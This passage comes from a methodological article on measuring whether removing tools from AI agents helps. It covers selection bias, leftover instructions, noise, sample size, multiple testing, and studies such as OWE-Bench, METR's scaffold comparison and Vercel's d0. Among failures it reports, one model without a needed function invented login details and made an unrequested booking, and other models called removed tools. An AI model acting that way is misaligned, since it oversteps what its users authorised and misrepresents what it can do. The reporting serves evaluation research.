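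Song and colleagues added instructions to call the tools, because they wanted to study what happens when models use them. They then analyzed only the cases in which the model made a call. Their description of the method doesn't mention limiting the no-tool scores to the same questions, and this matters a great deal. In the following invented example, the tool has no effect on any answer, but the model calls it more often when a question is hard:

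| | All questions | Correct without the tool | Questions with a call | Correct with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 54 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Hard | 40 | 20 (50%) | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| Total | 100 | 74 (74%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |

Comparing 74% with 60% makes a harmless tool appear to lower the score by 14 percentage points, even though the score on the same 40 questions is 60% with or without the tool.

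This selection probably affected some models more than others. In a separate test with 160 prompts, Song and colleagues measured how often each model followed an instruction to use a tool in its first response. Llama 4 always did, compared with 11% of the time for GPT-4 and 6% for Qwen 2.5. If the models behaved similarly on the main datasets, the GPT-4 and Qwen results come from a small and possibly unusual group of questions. Llama's results should be nearly free of selection, and they still show declines of 15.2% for reasoning and 18.4% for code.

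*Help or Hurdle?* is therefore reasonable evidence that pushing a model to look things up can hurt on questions it could answer alone. It can't show whether removing the tools would help the same models in an ordinary agent, where no instruction pushes them to look things up. Without that instruction, they might have called the tools rarely, or only when they needed them. The analysis also leaves out harm in runs without a tool call, and those runs accounted for most of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's wrong answers when it had an unneeded tool.

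The safest comparison includes every run in each arm, whether or not the agent called the tool. A third arm, with the tool available but no instruction to use it, would separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the tool itself.

An evaluator who also wants the effect on runs with a call can estimate it indirectly:

effect when called = difference between the arms ÷ share of runs with a call

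If an agent passes 57% of tasks with the tool and 60% without it, and calls it in 30% of runs, the tool lowers the pass rate by about 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 percentage points in the runs that use it. This estimate is valid only if having the tool makes no difference when the agent doesn't call it, so it would be meaningless for Flash-Lite.

### Instructions that still mention the tool

Suppose an evaluator removes a documentation search tool but leaves an instruction in the system prompt to search the documentation before editing. The agent may try to call the missing tool, look for another way to follow the instruction, or decide that the task is impossible. Any drop in score is then partly due to the leftover instruction.

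The system prompt may still refer to the removed tool, and so may a project's instruction file, a worked example, another tool's definition or an error message. Searching for the tool's name can miss references that don't use it exactly.

Li and colleagues had the same problem with skills, where deleting a script can leave behind an instruction to run it. They argue that testing the remaining text then measures how well the agent copes with a broken document. To avoid this, they identify nine kinds of dependency, such as links to files and terms defined elsewhere, and test only versions that keep everything the remaining text depends on. They don't rewrite that text, because the result would then combine the effects of deletion and rewriting.

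The same difficulty arises with tools, since deleting the instructions along with the tool changes two things at once. An extra arm solves it:

| Arm | Tool | Instructions about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No |

The difference between arms 1 and 2 is the effect of the instructions, and the difference between arms 2 and 3 is the effect of the tool. If the agent does better in arm 2 than in arm 1, the instructions may have led it to overuse a good tool.

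An agent may still act as if it has a tool after the tool and all mentions of it are removed from the prompt. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested models on requests that need a tool, with either no tools or only irrelevant ones available, and reports that improving a model's reasoning makes it more likely to hallucinate tool use. The task itself can therefore prompt a call. If a task says to look up today's exchange rate, the evaluator has to decide whether to keep it in a comparison where one arm can't look it up.

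### Models trained with the tool

Some models learn to use particular tools during training, and removing one of these tools leaves the model with less familiar substitutes. A model may also do badly with a well-designed tool because it resembles one from training but works slightly differently. In that case, removing the tool helps.

*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a possible example of this second problem. Pi, a coding scaffold, has an editing tool that takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that don't exist, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase". In the calls Ronacher inspected, the edits were correct, but Pi rejected them because of the extra fields. Older Claude models didn't add extra fields.

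The errors depended heavily on context. Ronacher couldn't reproduce them with a simple request to edit a file, but when he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the record halved the failure rate. A strict mode, which appears to stop the model from writing fields that the tool doesn't accept, eliminated the failures.

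Ronacher thinks Anthropic trained the newer models with Claude Code or something similar. Claude Code's editing tool has a simpler format with an optional extra field, and the program silently discards fields it doesn't recognize, so the model could add such fields during training without failing the task. This explanation fits the evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published the training details. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI has talked about training its models to use the patch tool in Codex. That tool works differently from Claude's, which replaces one piece of text with another. The results of an experiment with only one company's models could therefore reflect their training more than the tool.

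Controlled experiments show more clearly that training can have this effect. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), researchers trained models on records of successful runs and then renamed some of the actions. In a simulated online shop, for example, "click" became "press". The trained agent kept trying to click, even after the environment returned a message listing "find" and "press" as the only valid actions. Models without this training almost never used the old names.

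*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a small Qwen model to use tools, by having it imitate examples and by rewarding it for correct answers. Both versions performed worse after the researchers changed the tools or their outputs. The model trained by imitation became more dependent on familiar names, while the model trained with rewards was worse at recognizing tasks it couldn't do.

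An unfamiliar tool may still hurt performance after training. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trained a model to store information in files, retrieve it and use it later. The model completed all three steps in 20.9% of attempts when it edited files through the shell. A version that had to use a single patch tool, modeled on the one in Codex, did so in 15.6% after the same training. The researchers attribute the gap to the unfamiliar format, since the patch tool was powerful enough for the job.

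An evaluator can test whether familiarity explains a result by changing a tool's name or format while keeping its function the same. Suppose a Claude model scores 50% with an unfamiliar editing tool, 55% with only a shell, and 61% with an editor that uses Claude Code's format. Removing the unfamiliar editor helps, but replacing it with a familiar one helps more, so the model does benefit from having an editor. The evaluator can also run the test in reverse by renaming a familiar tool, although renaming may do harm for reasons other than lost familiarity. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) cites several studies in which renaming tools or their inputs lowered accuracy.

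### Freed context and budget

When a tool is removed, the agent no longer has to read the tool's definition or outputs, so it has more tokens and time for the task. If the agent's score rises, the tool may have been giving it bad information, or may just have been using up those tokens and time.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows how much context space can matter. The agent attempted 169 software issues with a context window of only 20,480 tokens and a limit of 480 seconds. In one arm, the scaffold kept the full record of the run. In the other, it shortened older tool results as the window filled up and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The agent solved 43 issues in the first arm and 72 in the second. Some of the gain could have come from the responses to repetition and stalling, because Lewis changed both things at once. With a larger window, there would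 also be less to gain from shortening tool results.

Failed tool calls also take up space in the agent's context. Cursor's *continually improving agent harness* describes how the errors left there make the agent's later decisions worse, which the company calls "context rot". Removing a tool that often fails could therefore improve the agent's work with other tools.

Even when both arms have the same overall budget, removing a tool changes how the agent can spend it. *Pixelis* (2026) tests an image-analysis agent by disabling one tool at a time while keeping the model, its settings and the budget the same. This prevents one arm from getting more resources than the other, but an agent that would have spent a third of its budget on the disabled tool can now spend that third elsewhere.

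The freed budget is part of the tool's real effect if the agent will always work under the same limit. It is a confound if the evaluator wants to know whether the tool's information is useful, because shortening the tool's definition or output might then be a better fix than removing the tool.

Li and colleagues separate the two effects by running each test twice. They delete part of a skill in one version and replace it with neutral text of the same length in the other. The same method would work for a tool's definition. For example, with invented scores:

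| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Tool available | 60 |
| Tool removed, with neutral text of the same length as its definition | 62 |
| Tool removed | 66 |

Removing the tool gains 6 points, but only 2 come from losing the tool itself and the other 4 from the shorter prompt. This split assumes that the neutral text does no harm beyond taking up space, which may be wrong if the text confuses the model. It also accounts only for the tool's definition, not for the tool's outputs, which are much harder to imitate because they arrive during the run and vary in length.

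A simpler check is to run both arms with the normal budget and again with a much larger one. If the gain from removal disappears with the larger budget, the tool was probably wasteful rather than misleading. The evaluator should also record how many runs in each arm hit a limit. A larger budget won't help if the model gets worse at using a long record before the context window is full.

### Removing a tool in the middle of a run

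*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an MCP server can add or remove tools during a session and notify the scaffold, which then fetches the new list. One arm of the evaluation might therefore lose a tool by accident, or an evaluator might remove one mid-session on purpose to see how the agent responds.

An agent that loses a tool partway through a run keeps the results it already got from that tool. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) tested this in OpenHands, a coding scaffold. A temporary tool doubled the number 21, and the result, 42, went into a file. After the server removed the tool, the scaffold refused a further call to it, but the file was still readable. This is how the software should work, but such a run doesn't show how an agent performs without ever having the tool. Earlier outputs also stay in the agent's context unless the scaffold deletes them.

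Models may also try to call a tool that has been removed. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a benchmark that withholds a necessary function for one turn of a conversation and then restores it. The right response during that turn is to say that the request can't be carried out. GPT-5.4 did so at some point in 65.5% of conversations. The largest xLAM-2 model, which was trained specifically to call tools, did so in only 17.0%. A smaller xLAM-2 model called the missing function in 92.3% of the conversations in which it never refused.

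The benchmark's score did not reflect most of this. The largest xLAM-2 model passed 76.5% of the conversations, because the function came back on the next turn and the model could then reach the correct final state. In another conversation, a model without the function it needed invented login details and made a booking nobody had asked for. An evaluator who looked only at final scores could conclude that temporarily losing a tool does no harm.

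The result also depends on how the scaffold handles these calls. Zhao and colleagues tried withdrawing suspicious calls, including calls to missing functions and calls with made-up inputs. When the scaffold prompted the model to respond again without calling a tool, accuracy fell for almost every model family. When the scaffold replaced the call with a fixed message declining the request, accuracy stayed the same or improved. Two evaluators could therefore remove the same tool from the same model and get different scores because their scaffolds handle bad calls differently.

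To measure the effect of removing a tool, the evaluator should keep the tool list fixed from the first prompt onwards and log it at every step to catch accidental changes. An experiment on losing a tool suddenly, partway through a run, also needs an arm that keeps the tool and another that never has it. If an agent does worse after losing the tool than one that never had it, the disruption is probably the cause. For instance, the agent may be following a plan that no longer works.

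## Noise, selection and sample size

In the 100-task example, the agent passes 16 tasks only without the tool and 10 only with it. Even if the evaluator changed nothing except the tool, the six-point gain from removing it could be luck.

### The exact McNemar test

The exact McNemar test treats the 26 discordant tasks as coin tosses and ignores the other 74. The p-value is the chance that 26 tosses split at least as unevenly as 16 to 10, in either direction:

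p = 2 × [C(26,16) + C(26,17) + … + C(26,26)] ÷ 2²⁶ ≈ 0.33

C(26,16) is the number of ways to choose 16 tasks out of 26. If the tool had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would occur about a third of the time, so the six-point gain is very weak evidence that the tool does harm. With 26 discordant tasks, the split would have to be at least 19 to 7 for p to fall below 0.05.

A much smaller experiment can give stronger evidence if most of the tasks whose outcome changes do so in the same direction. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example with 20 tasks in which a new method fixes eight failures and breaks one success, for a p-value of 0.04.

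Some evaluators use a chi-squared approximation of the test. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design neutron instruments, uses the exact version because the approximation is unreliable when there are few discordant tasks. It also reports the discordant counts alongside the p-values, so readers can see how few tasks a difference rests on. This is good practice because "16 against 10" is much harder to misread than "+6 points".

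### How many tasks a six-point gap needs

Suppose that removing the tool really does gain six points. The power of an experiment is the chance that it detects a real effect, usually at p < 0.05, and researchers often aim for 80%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for the number of tasks this takes. For pass-or-fail tasks, it is equivalent to:

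tasks needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *g*²) ÷ *g*²

Here *d* is the share of discordant tasks and *g* is the true gap. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *d* = 0.26 and *g* = 0.06, the formula gives about 560 tasks. The exact test needs slightly more, because its power was about three percentage points lower than the approximate test's in Kotawala's simulations.

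With 100 tasks, the chance of detecting the six-point gap is about 22%. The true gap would have to be about 14 points for the chance of detecting it to reach 80%.

| Share of tasks that are discordant | 3-point gap | 6-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1,130 tasks | 280 | 90 |
| 26% | 2,260 tasks | 560 | 200 |

Halving the gap between the two arms roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it, while halving the discordance roughly halves that number. Low discordance is how Fan and colleagues could find a significant gain of 3.6 points (18 tasks) for Nemotron-3 550B on SWE-Bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. A net difference of 18 is significant only if no more than about 75 tasks are discordant, so the two arms must have agreed on at least 85% of the benchmark.

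An evaluation needs far fewer tasks if both arms run the same ones. With different tasks in each arm, detecting the six-point gap would take about 1,010 tasks per arm. Across 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that the number of questions required was typically 2.15 times as high under the unpaired formula as under the paired one.

Evaluators can also get the number of tasks wrong by adapting a calculator meant for unpaired data. If they take the figure from some popular calculators, including G\*Power, and scale it down to account for pairing, they get about half the correct number. In this example, they would plan for 280 tasks instead of 560.

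All these figures assume that the tasks are independent. If a tool is bad at handling one software project, it may hurt on every task from that project, and 20 such tasks provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones. The usual correction multiplies the number of tasks by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the average number of tasks in a group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the tool's effects are within a group. With groups of 20 and an ICC of 0.05, the evaluator would need about 1,090 tasks rather than 560. The correction can be far larger. When Kotawala grouped the questions in a general knowledge benchmark by subject, the number needed to separate one pair of models rose from 432 to 13,621.

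### What repeated runs add

Few agent benchmarks have 560 tasks, so evaluators often run each task several times instead. How much this helps depends partly on how much identical runs differ.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models in two scaffolds at two temperatures on SWE-Bench Verified. They repeated the whole benchmark ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical repeats was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't eliminate the variation.

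In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero started with the same 93 tokens while working on a bug in Django, a web framework. One then wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. If an evaluator had removed a tool between these two runs, they might have wrongly concluded that the tool caused the first run's failure.

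The median standard deviation between repeats was 1.5 percentage points. If the tasks vary independently, this implies that two identically configured runs on 500 tasks give different results on roughly 22% of them (2 × 500 × 0.015²). The 26% discordance in the 100-task example is only slightly higher, so it could come almost entirely from randomness between runs.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise, which comes from running the same model again on the same question, from data noise, which comes from having a limited sample of questions. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the prediction noise. For *k* runs of each task in each arm:

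variance of a task's measured difference = variance of the tool's true effect across tasks + run noise ÷ *k*

In the example, the total variance with one run is 0.2564. Suppose that 0.22 of this is run noise and the remaining 0.0364 reflects real differences between tasks. Detecting a six-point gap with 80% power then requires:

| Runs of each task in each arm | Tasks needed | Total runs per arm |
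|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 560 |
| 3 | 240 | 720 |
| 5 | 175 | 875 |
| 10 | 127 | 1,270 |

Repeating tasks reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the total number of runs. If more tasks are available, running new ones is a better use of money than repeating old ones. Repeats make sense when good tasks are scarce, as they usually are.

Five runs per task in each arm are enough to tell whether the tool hurts performance on these 100 tasks, because run noise is then the only source of error. Using the same 100 tasks to tell whether the tool hurts performance on similar tasks in general would take about 24 runs per task.

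A paired bootstrap can use repeated runs of each task, which the McNemar test can't. The evaluator samples tasks with replacement, keeps all of each task's runs together, and recalculates the gap between performance with and without the tool. After thousands of such samples, the middle 95% of the gaps gives a 95% confidence interval.

### The cost of picking winners

An evaluator who suspects several tools may remove each one in turn and keep the toolset with the best score. Choosing the best score exaggerates the gain. Suppose that ten tools have no effect, and that the evaluator estimates the effect of removing each one with a standard error of 3 points. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten will be 4.6 points on average (1.54 standard errors), even though the true effect is zero.

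| Harmless tools tested | Best apparent gain, standard error of 3 points | Best apparent gain, standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

The standard error in the 100-task example is about 5 points. If the tool in that example was the one with the largest gain among ten candidates, its six-point gain is smaller than the largest gain chance alone would produce on average.

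The estimates usually aren't independent, because the evaluator compares every removal with the same runs of the full toolset. If each arm is equally noisy, the expected gain from luck falls from 4.6 to about 3.3 points. However, an unlucky set of runs with the full toolset would make all ten removals look good, which could easily convince someone that the agent has too many tools.

Choosing the better toolset separately for each task is even more misleading. In the example, an agent with the right toolset for every task would appear to pass 76 tasks. But if an agent passes 60% of tasks, and two runs with the same toolset disagree on 22% of them, then 71% of tasks will be passed by at least one of the two runs. Most of the apparent gain could come from having a second attempt.

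Reporting the gap between the best and worst conditions causes a similar problem. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on questions that require browsing and reading files. The main measure was the best scaffold's accuracy minus the worst's. For GPT-5.5 on the harder questions, this gap was 6 points, and Starace notes that its 95% interval narrowly excludes zero. But a maximum minus a minimum can never be negative, so such an interval will tend to exclude zero even when the scaffolds are equally good. With three equally good scaffolds and an independent error of 2 points in each score, the expected gap is 3.4 points.

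### Confirming the choice

The simplest remedy is to choose the toolset on the development set and measure its effect on the test set. Luck on the development tasks doesn't carry over to the test tasks, so a harmless tool that seemed to lower the development score by 4.6 points will, on average, not lower the test score. METR's advice to fix tradeoff failures only on the development set guards against the same bias.

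The evaluator also has to run the full toolset on the test set, and should report the gain measured there rather than the average gain across the two sets. Splitting the tasks leaves fewer of them to confirm a gain. An evaluator with 560 tasks who uses half of them to choose a toolset has only about a 50% chance of confirming a real six-point gain on the other half.

If there aren't enough tasks to split, the evaluator can make the significance threshold stricter. Ten independent tests of harmless tools will give at least one result with p < 0.05 about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten would need p < 0.005. This raises the number of tasks needed for the six-point gap from 560 to about 950. Holm's method is never stricter than Bonferroni and often finds more significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with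 0.05 ÷ 10, the next with 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

Some results are strong enough that the correction hardly matters. The two significant cost savings that Yang and colleagues found had p-values of 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 2.0 × 10⁻⁹. *NeutronGym* takes a rougher approach, reporting more than a dozen uncorrected p-values but treating only those below 0.001 as confirmed.

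Checking the results after each batch and stopping once p falls below 0.05 is another way of running many tests. The evaluator should fix the number of runs beforehand or use a method designed for repeated checks. Such methods require larger samples, and in one of Kotawala's examples the required number of questions roughly doubled.

Corrections work only if the evaluator counts every test, including those that found nothing. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators register their goals, design and analysis plan before collecting data, then document and justify any changes. They borrow the idea from medicine and psychology, where researchers had often reported only their favorable results. A plan for a tool-removal experiment could name the tool, the tasks, the number of runs, the statistical test, and the rules for excluding broken runs.

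Starace registered such a plan, and the results contradicted two of its predictions. More capable models were not less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, and a scaffold that plans first did not do better on questions involving files.

The plan also makes the study's problems easier to see. Every arm was supposed to have the same tools, but the simplest scaffold ran with a web browser while the other two had web search and a text editor, so comparisons with that scaffold mix the effects of the scaffold and the tools. A software fault also stopped many runs. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the gap between scaffolds was 14 points when the faulty runs counted as failures and 28 points when they were excluded. Starace reports both, but an evaluator who decided how to treat broken runs after seeing the scores could have reported just one of them.

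### OWE-Bench's search experiment

"No significant difference" can mean that a tool has little effect or that the experiment was too small to detect its effect. In the 100-task example, the 95% interval for the effect of removing the tool runs from about −4 to +16 points, so the tool could be slightly useful or substantially harmful.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better-measured null result for web search. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, each with a time limit of 4 to 18 hours. Scores are continuous, with 1 as the estimated ceiling. Five models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) attempted every task eight times with web search and eight times without it, for a total of 2,080 runs.

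The search tools covered a snapshot of the web from October 1, 2026, so that later pages couldn't affect the results. Both arms had the same budget and the same prompt, except for a short section on whether the agent had web access.

Access to search raised the mean score by 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.018. At the limits of that interval, removing search would raise the mean score by about 1 point out of 100 or lower it by about 2. An evaluator who had decided beforehand to ignore effects smaller than 2 points could conclude that search was neither useful nor counterproductive here.

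The interval is narrow even though there are only 26 tasks, because each task's average in each arm comes from 40 runs. The bootstrap resampled the tasks and then the runs within them, so the interval accounts for variation both between tasks and between runs of the same task. When Cole and colleagues tested each task separately, no difference remained significant after correcting for 26 tests.

This result is limited because only 13% of the runs with search available used it. If search matters only when the agent uses it, dividing the overall effect by 0.13 gives an effect of about +0.02 in those runs, with an interval from roughly −0.08 to +0.14. The main experiment therefore shows that offering search made little difference, but this interval is too wide to conclude the same about using it.

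In a follow-up on five of the tasks, Cole and colleagues told Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to research earlier work before writing any code. This time, 79 of 80 runs searched. The control runs had no web access but received a matching instruction to research the problem using what they already knew and the files available. Without that instruction, the comparison would have mixed the effect of searching with the effect of stopping to think about earlier work.

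In the follow-up, the difference between the arms was 0.000, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.035. This makes it unlikely that the first result was due only to agents ignoring a useful tool. However, the interval uses 1.96 standard errors across just five tasks, and the usual adjustment for such a small sample would widen it to about ±0.05. The control runs also took place two days after the search runs.

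The transcripts help explain why search had so little effect. Reviewers read 363 runs that used the web, including some from other models and pilots, and judged that retrieved material helped the final product in 72 of them. But of the 180 retrieved ideas that reached a final product, 132 also appeared in the same model's runs without web access. A reviewer who read only the search runs could easily have concluded that search was valuable.

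The result may not apply to other kinds of work. Cole and colleagues accepted a task only if adapting published methods still left a lot of engineering to do, which limits how much a search could help. The agents also couldn't download any code or packages they found.

Another experiment in *OWE-Bench* shows the risk of planning a sample size from a guess. Cole and colleagues compared two instructions for improving finished work, using 192 pairs of runs. They expected the paired differences to have a standard deviation of 0.08, but it was 0.129. The smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect therefore rose from about 0.016 to 0.026. A pilot with repeated runs gives a better basis for choosing the sample size.

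### METR's comparison of scaffolds

In February 2026, METR tested whether AI developers' own coding scaffolds, which have more elaborate prompts and tools, do better than its simpler default ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with ReAct, a basic loop of acting and reading the result. For GPT-5, it compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several possible actions before each step. METR measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

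Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which is almost exactly a tie. Codex, which has the simpler loop, beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it did somewhat worse, but not significantly. These percentages show which scaffold did better and how consistently, but we would need an interval for the difference in time horizon to see how large a difference the experiment could have missed.

METR also checked whether the company scaffolds had run out of tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens in both scaffolds, and its score in Claude Code still seemed to be rising near that limit. When METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, the preliminary time horizon barely changed, so the token limit probably doesn't explain why Claude Code didn't outperform the other scaffold.

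Two features of the comparison could have biased it in opposite directions. METR looked for technical faults only in tasks where the company scaffolds did much worse than its own, and corrected the scores when it found some. This could only help the company scaffolds. Preliminary measurements also suggested that, of METR's two default scaffolds, ReAct was better for Opus 4.5 and Triframe was better for GPT-5. If some of that advantage was luck, the comparison slightly favored METR's scaffolds.

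The scaffolds differ in their prompts and loops as well as their tools, so this comparison wasn't a tool-removal experiment. It does suggest that a much more elaborate scaffold doesn't necessarily improve a model's performance. METR notes that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its tests run without human input. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, although no user was there to reply.

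### Vercel's five queries

In December 2025, the web hosting company Vercel published one of the more dramatic reports of a gain from removing tools. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes d0, an internal agent that answers employees' questions by querying a database. After Vercel removed most of d0's tools, its success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and it was 3.5 times as fast.

The old agent answered four of the five test queries and the new one answered all five, so the improvement in success rate comes from one query. With a single discordant task, the exact McNemar p-value is 1. Even if the old agent had failed all five and the new one had passed them all, p would have been 0.06, so no result from five queries, each run once, could have been significant.

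*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) faced the same limit in its comparisons of AI and human judges, several of which split five to zero and still weren't significant. The limit also applies to Iskandar's APEX-SWE ablation, which had at most five discordant tasks in any comparison.

The evidence on speed is a little better, since Vercel reports that the new agent won every comparison. But one query has a large effect on the average. The old agent took 724 seconds on it and failed, while the new one took 141 seconds. Without that query, the new agent is about 2.6 times as fast instead of 3.5. The reported step counts also seem inconsistent. The old agent's average of about 12 steps implies about 60 over the five queries, but it took 100 on the failed query alone.

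It's also unclear what caused the improvement. Vercel's post lists the shell as the new agent's only tool, but the published code also includes a tool for running database queries. The old agent had 17 tools, including the one for database queries, so Vercel removed 16 and added the shell. It also gave the agent direct access to the files that describe the company's data, and thinks the change worked only because those files were already clear and well organized.

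A month later, Vercel's *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, written with the evaluation company Braintrust, reported a larger test on a different task, answering questions about a collection of GitHub issues and code changes. An agent that queried a database got 100% right, while one that searched files with a shell got 52.7% right and cost 6.5 times as much.

Part of that gap came from faults in the test. Some shell commands that should have taken milliseconds timed out after ten seconds, and five questions had wrong or ambiguous reference answers. The gap narrowed considerably after Vercel and Braintrust fixed these problems. A larger sample would not have helped with either fault, because it reduces random error but not errors that consistently favor one arm.

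An agent with both the shell and the database consistently got 100%, but used about twice as many tokens as the agent with only the database. The two posts don't contradict each other, because the slimmed-down d0 also had both a shell and a way to query the database, and neither test supports giving a data agent only a shell.

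## Remove, repair or instruct, and what the new score means

When an experiment shows that a tool hurts an agent's performance, removing it is the simplest response, but the agent also loses whatever the tool did well. An evaluator can often keep the tool and fix the cause of the harm.

| Response | What changes | Harm it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The agent loses the tool and its definition | Any harm, but the benefits go too |
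| Instruct | The prompt explains when to use the tool | Refusals and overuse |
| Gate | A program steps in at certain points in the run | Stopping too early |
| Hide until needed | The definition loads only when the agent looks for it | Crowded prompts and wrong choices |
| Repair | The tool's inputs, outputs or description | Failed calls, poor or oversized outputs |

An evaluator should compare each fix with removal as well as with the original tool. Otherwise, a fix can look successful even though the agent would do better without the tool.

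### Instructing the model

Paturi and colleagues tried to recover the answers that models lost when they had an unneeded tool. They added an instruction to the system prompt saying that tools are optional, that having one doesn't limit what the model may answer, and that the model should answer directly if the tool doesn't suit the question. (They call it a one-sentence instruction, but it is four sentences long.)

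Across the six models, correct answers rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, compared with 98.2% when the models had no tool. The instruction also affected questions that did need the tool:

| Model | Correct, tool not needed | Correct, tool needed | Called the needed tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% → 83.6% | 35.0% → 87.2% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% → 64.4% | 78.8% → 95.8% | 85.8% → 90.0% |
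| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% → 93.8% | 98.6% → 94.0% | 99.2% → 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% → 93.4% | 95.4% → 86.8% | 98.2% → 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6% → 95.2% | 84.6% → 79.8% | 94.4% → 72.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% → 97.6% | 86.0% → 85.4% | 99.6% → 89.8% |

Llama gained the most, 45.6 percentage points on questions that didn't need the tool and even more on questions that did. GPT-OSS called the tool much less often when it needed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer correct answers when it needed the tool, but it called the tool as often as before, so less frequent tool use can't explain that loss.

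Whether the instruction is worth adding depends on how often the tasks need the tool. With the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro gains 27.8 points on questions that don't need the tool and loses 8.6 on questions that do, so its overall score rises unless more than about 76% of the questions need the tool. Removing the tool would give a higher score than adding the instruction only if fewer than about 7% of questions needed the tool, assuming the model would get all of those wrong without it.

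Paturi and colleagues wrote the instruction after seeing the failures and tested it on the same 500 questions. The instruction is general enough that overfitting seems unlikely, but new questions would be a fairer test.

### Gating the agent's decisions

A gate leaves the tool in place and intervenes during the run. *Are Tools All We Need?* describes a gate called G-STEP, which is meant to keep a model with a calculator from stopping before it finishes the calculation.

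When the model tries to submit an answer, a small neural network (the gate) estimates the probability that the model should continue, based on features of the run such as the remaining budget and signs of uncertainty in the reasoning. If the probability is at least 5%, the scaffold prompts the model to make at least one more tool call. The researchers trained the network mainly to recognize problems that the model failed with the calculator but solved without it. A second version of the gate also makes the model reflect in words after using the calculator.

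The table shows accuracy on questions that the researchers did not use for training:

| Tasks | Model | With tools | With the gate | Gate and reflection | Without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Qwen3-4B | 50.64% | 69.12% | 74.88% | 82.64% |
| Math | Qwen3-32B | 73.28% | 77.04% | 77.44% | 91.20% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 73.18% | 74.97% | 74.53% | 76.87% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | 83.02% | 82.90% | 82.10% | 84.15% |
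| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 86.37% | 85.81% | 87.04% | 87.15% |

On the math problems, the better version recovered 76% of Qwen3-4B's loss from using the calculator, but only 23% of Qwen3-32B's and 5% of GPT-4.1-mini's. The paper also reports that GPT-4.1-mini recovered 86% of its loss on HotpotQA, but that loss was only 0.78 points, so the recovery amounts to about six answers out of 895.

The models did better without tools in every row, so removing them is better for these tasks. A gate would make more sense for an agent that also has to do arithmetic it can't do without them. The 5% threshold is so low that the gate may tell the model to continue almost every time. Comparing the gate with a rule that always requires another step would show whether the trained network adds anything.

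### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

If an agent has too many tools, the scaffold can hide most of them until the agent looks for them. GitHub did this with Copilot, its coding assistant, in the VS Code editor. According to its post *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools*, the assistant had about 40 built-in tools and tended to ignore explicit instructions, misuse tools and make unnecessary calls.

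GitHub kept 13 core tools visible, including those for reading and editing files, searching, and using the terminal. It sorted the rest into four groups that the model can open, covering notebooks, web interaction, the editor's workspace and testing. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, success rates rose by 2 to 5 percentage points on benchmarks including SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Verified. In a live test with users, responses finished an average of 400 milliseconds sooner.

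The improvement in success rates is uncertain because it is about the same size as the gap that Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found between the best and worst of ten identical runs, and GitHub published no error bars. GitHub also chose the 13 tools partly from performance data. If those data came from the same benchmarks, some of the gain could be due to chance in how the tools were selected.

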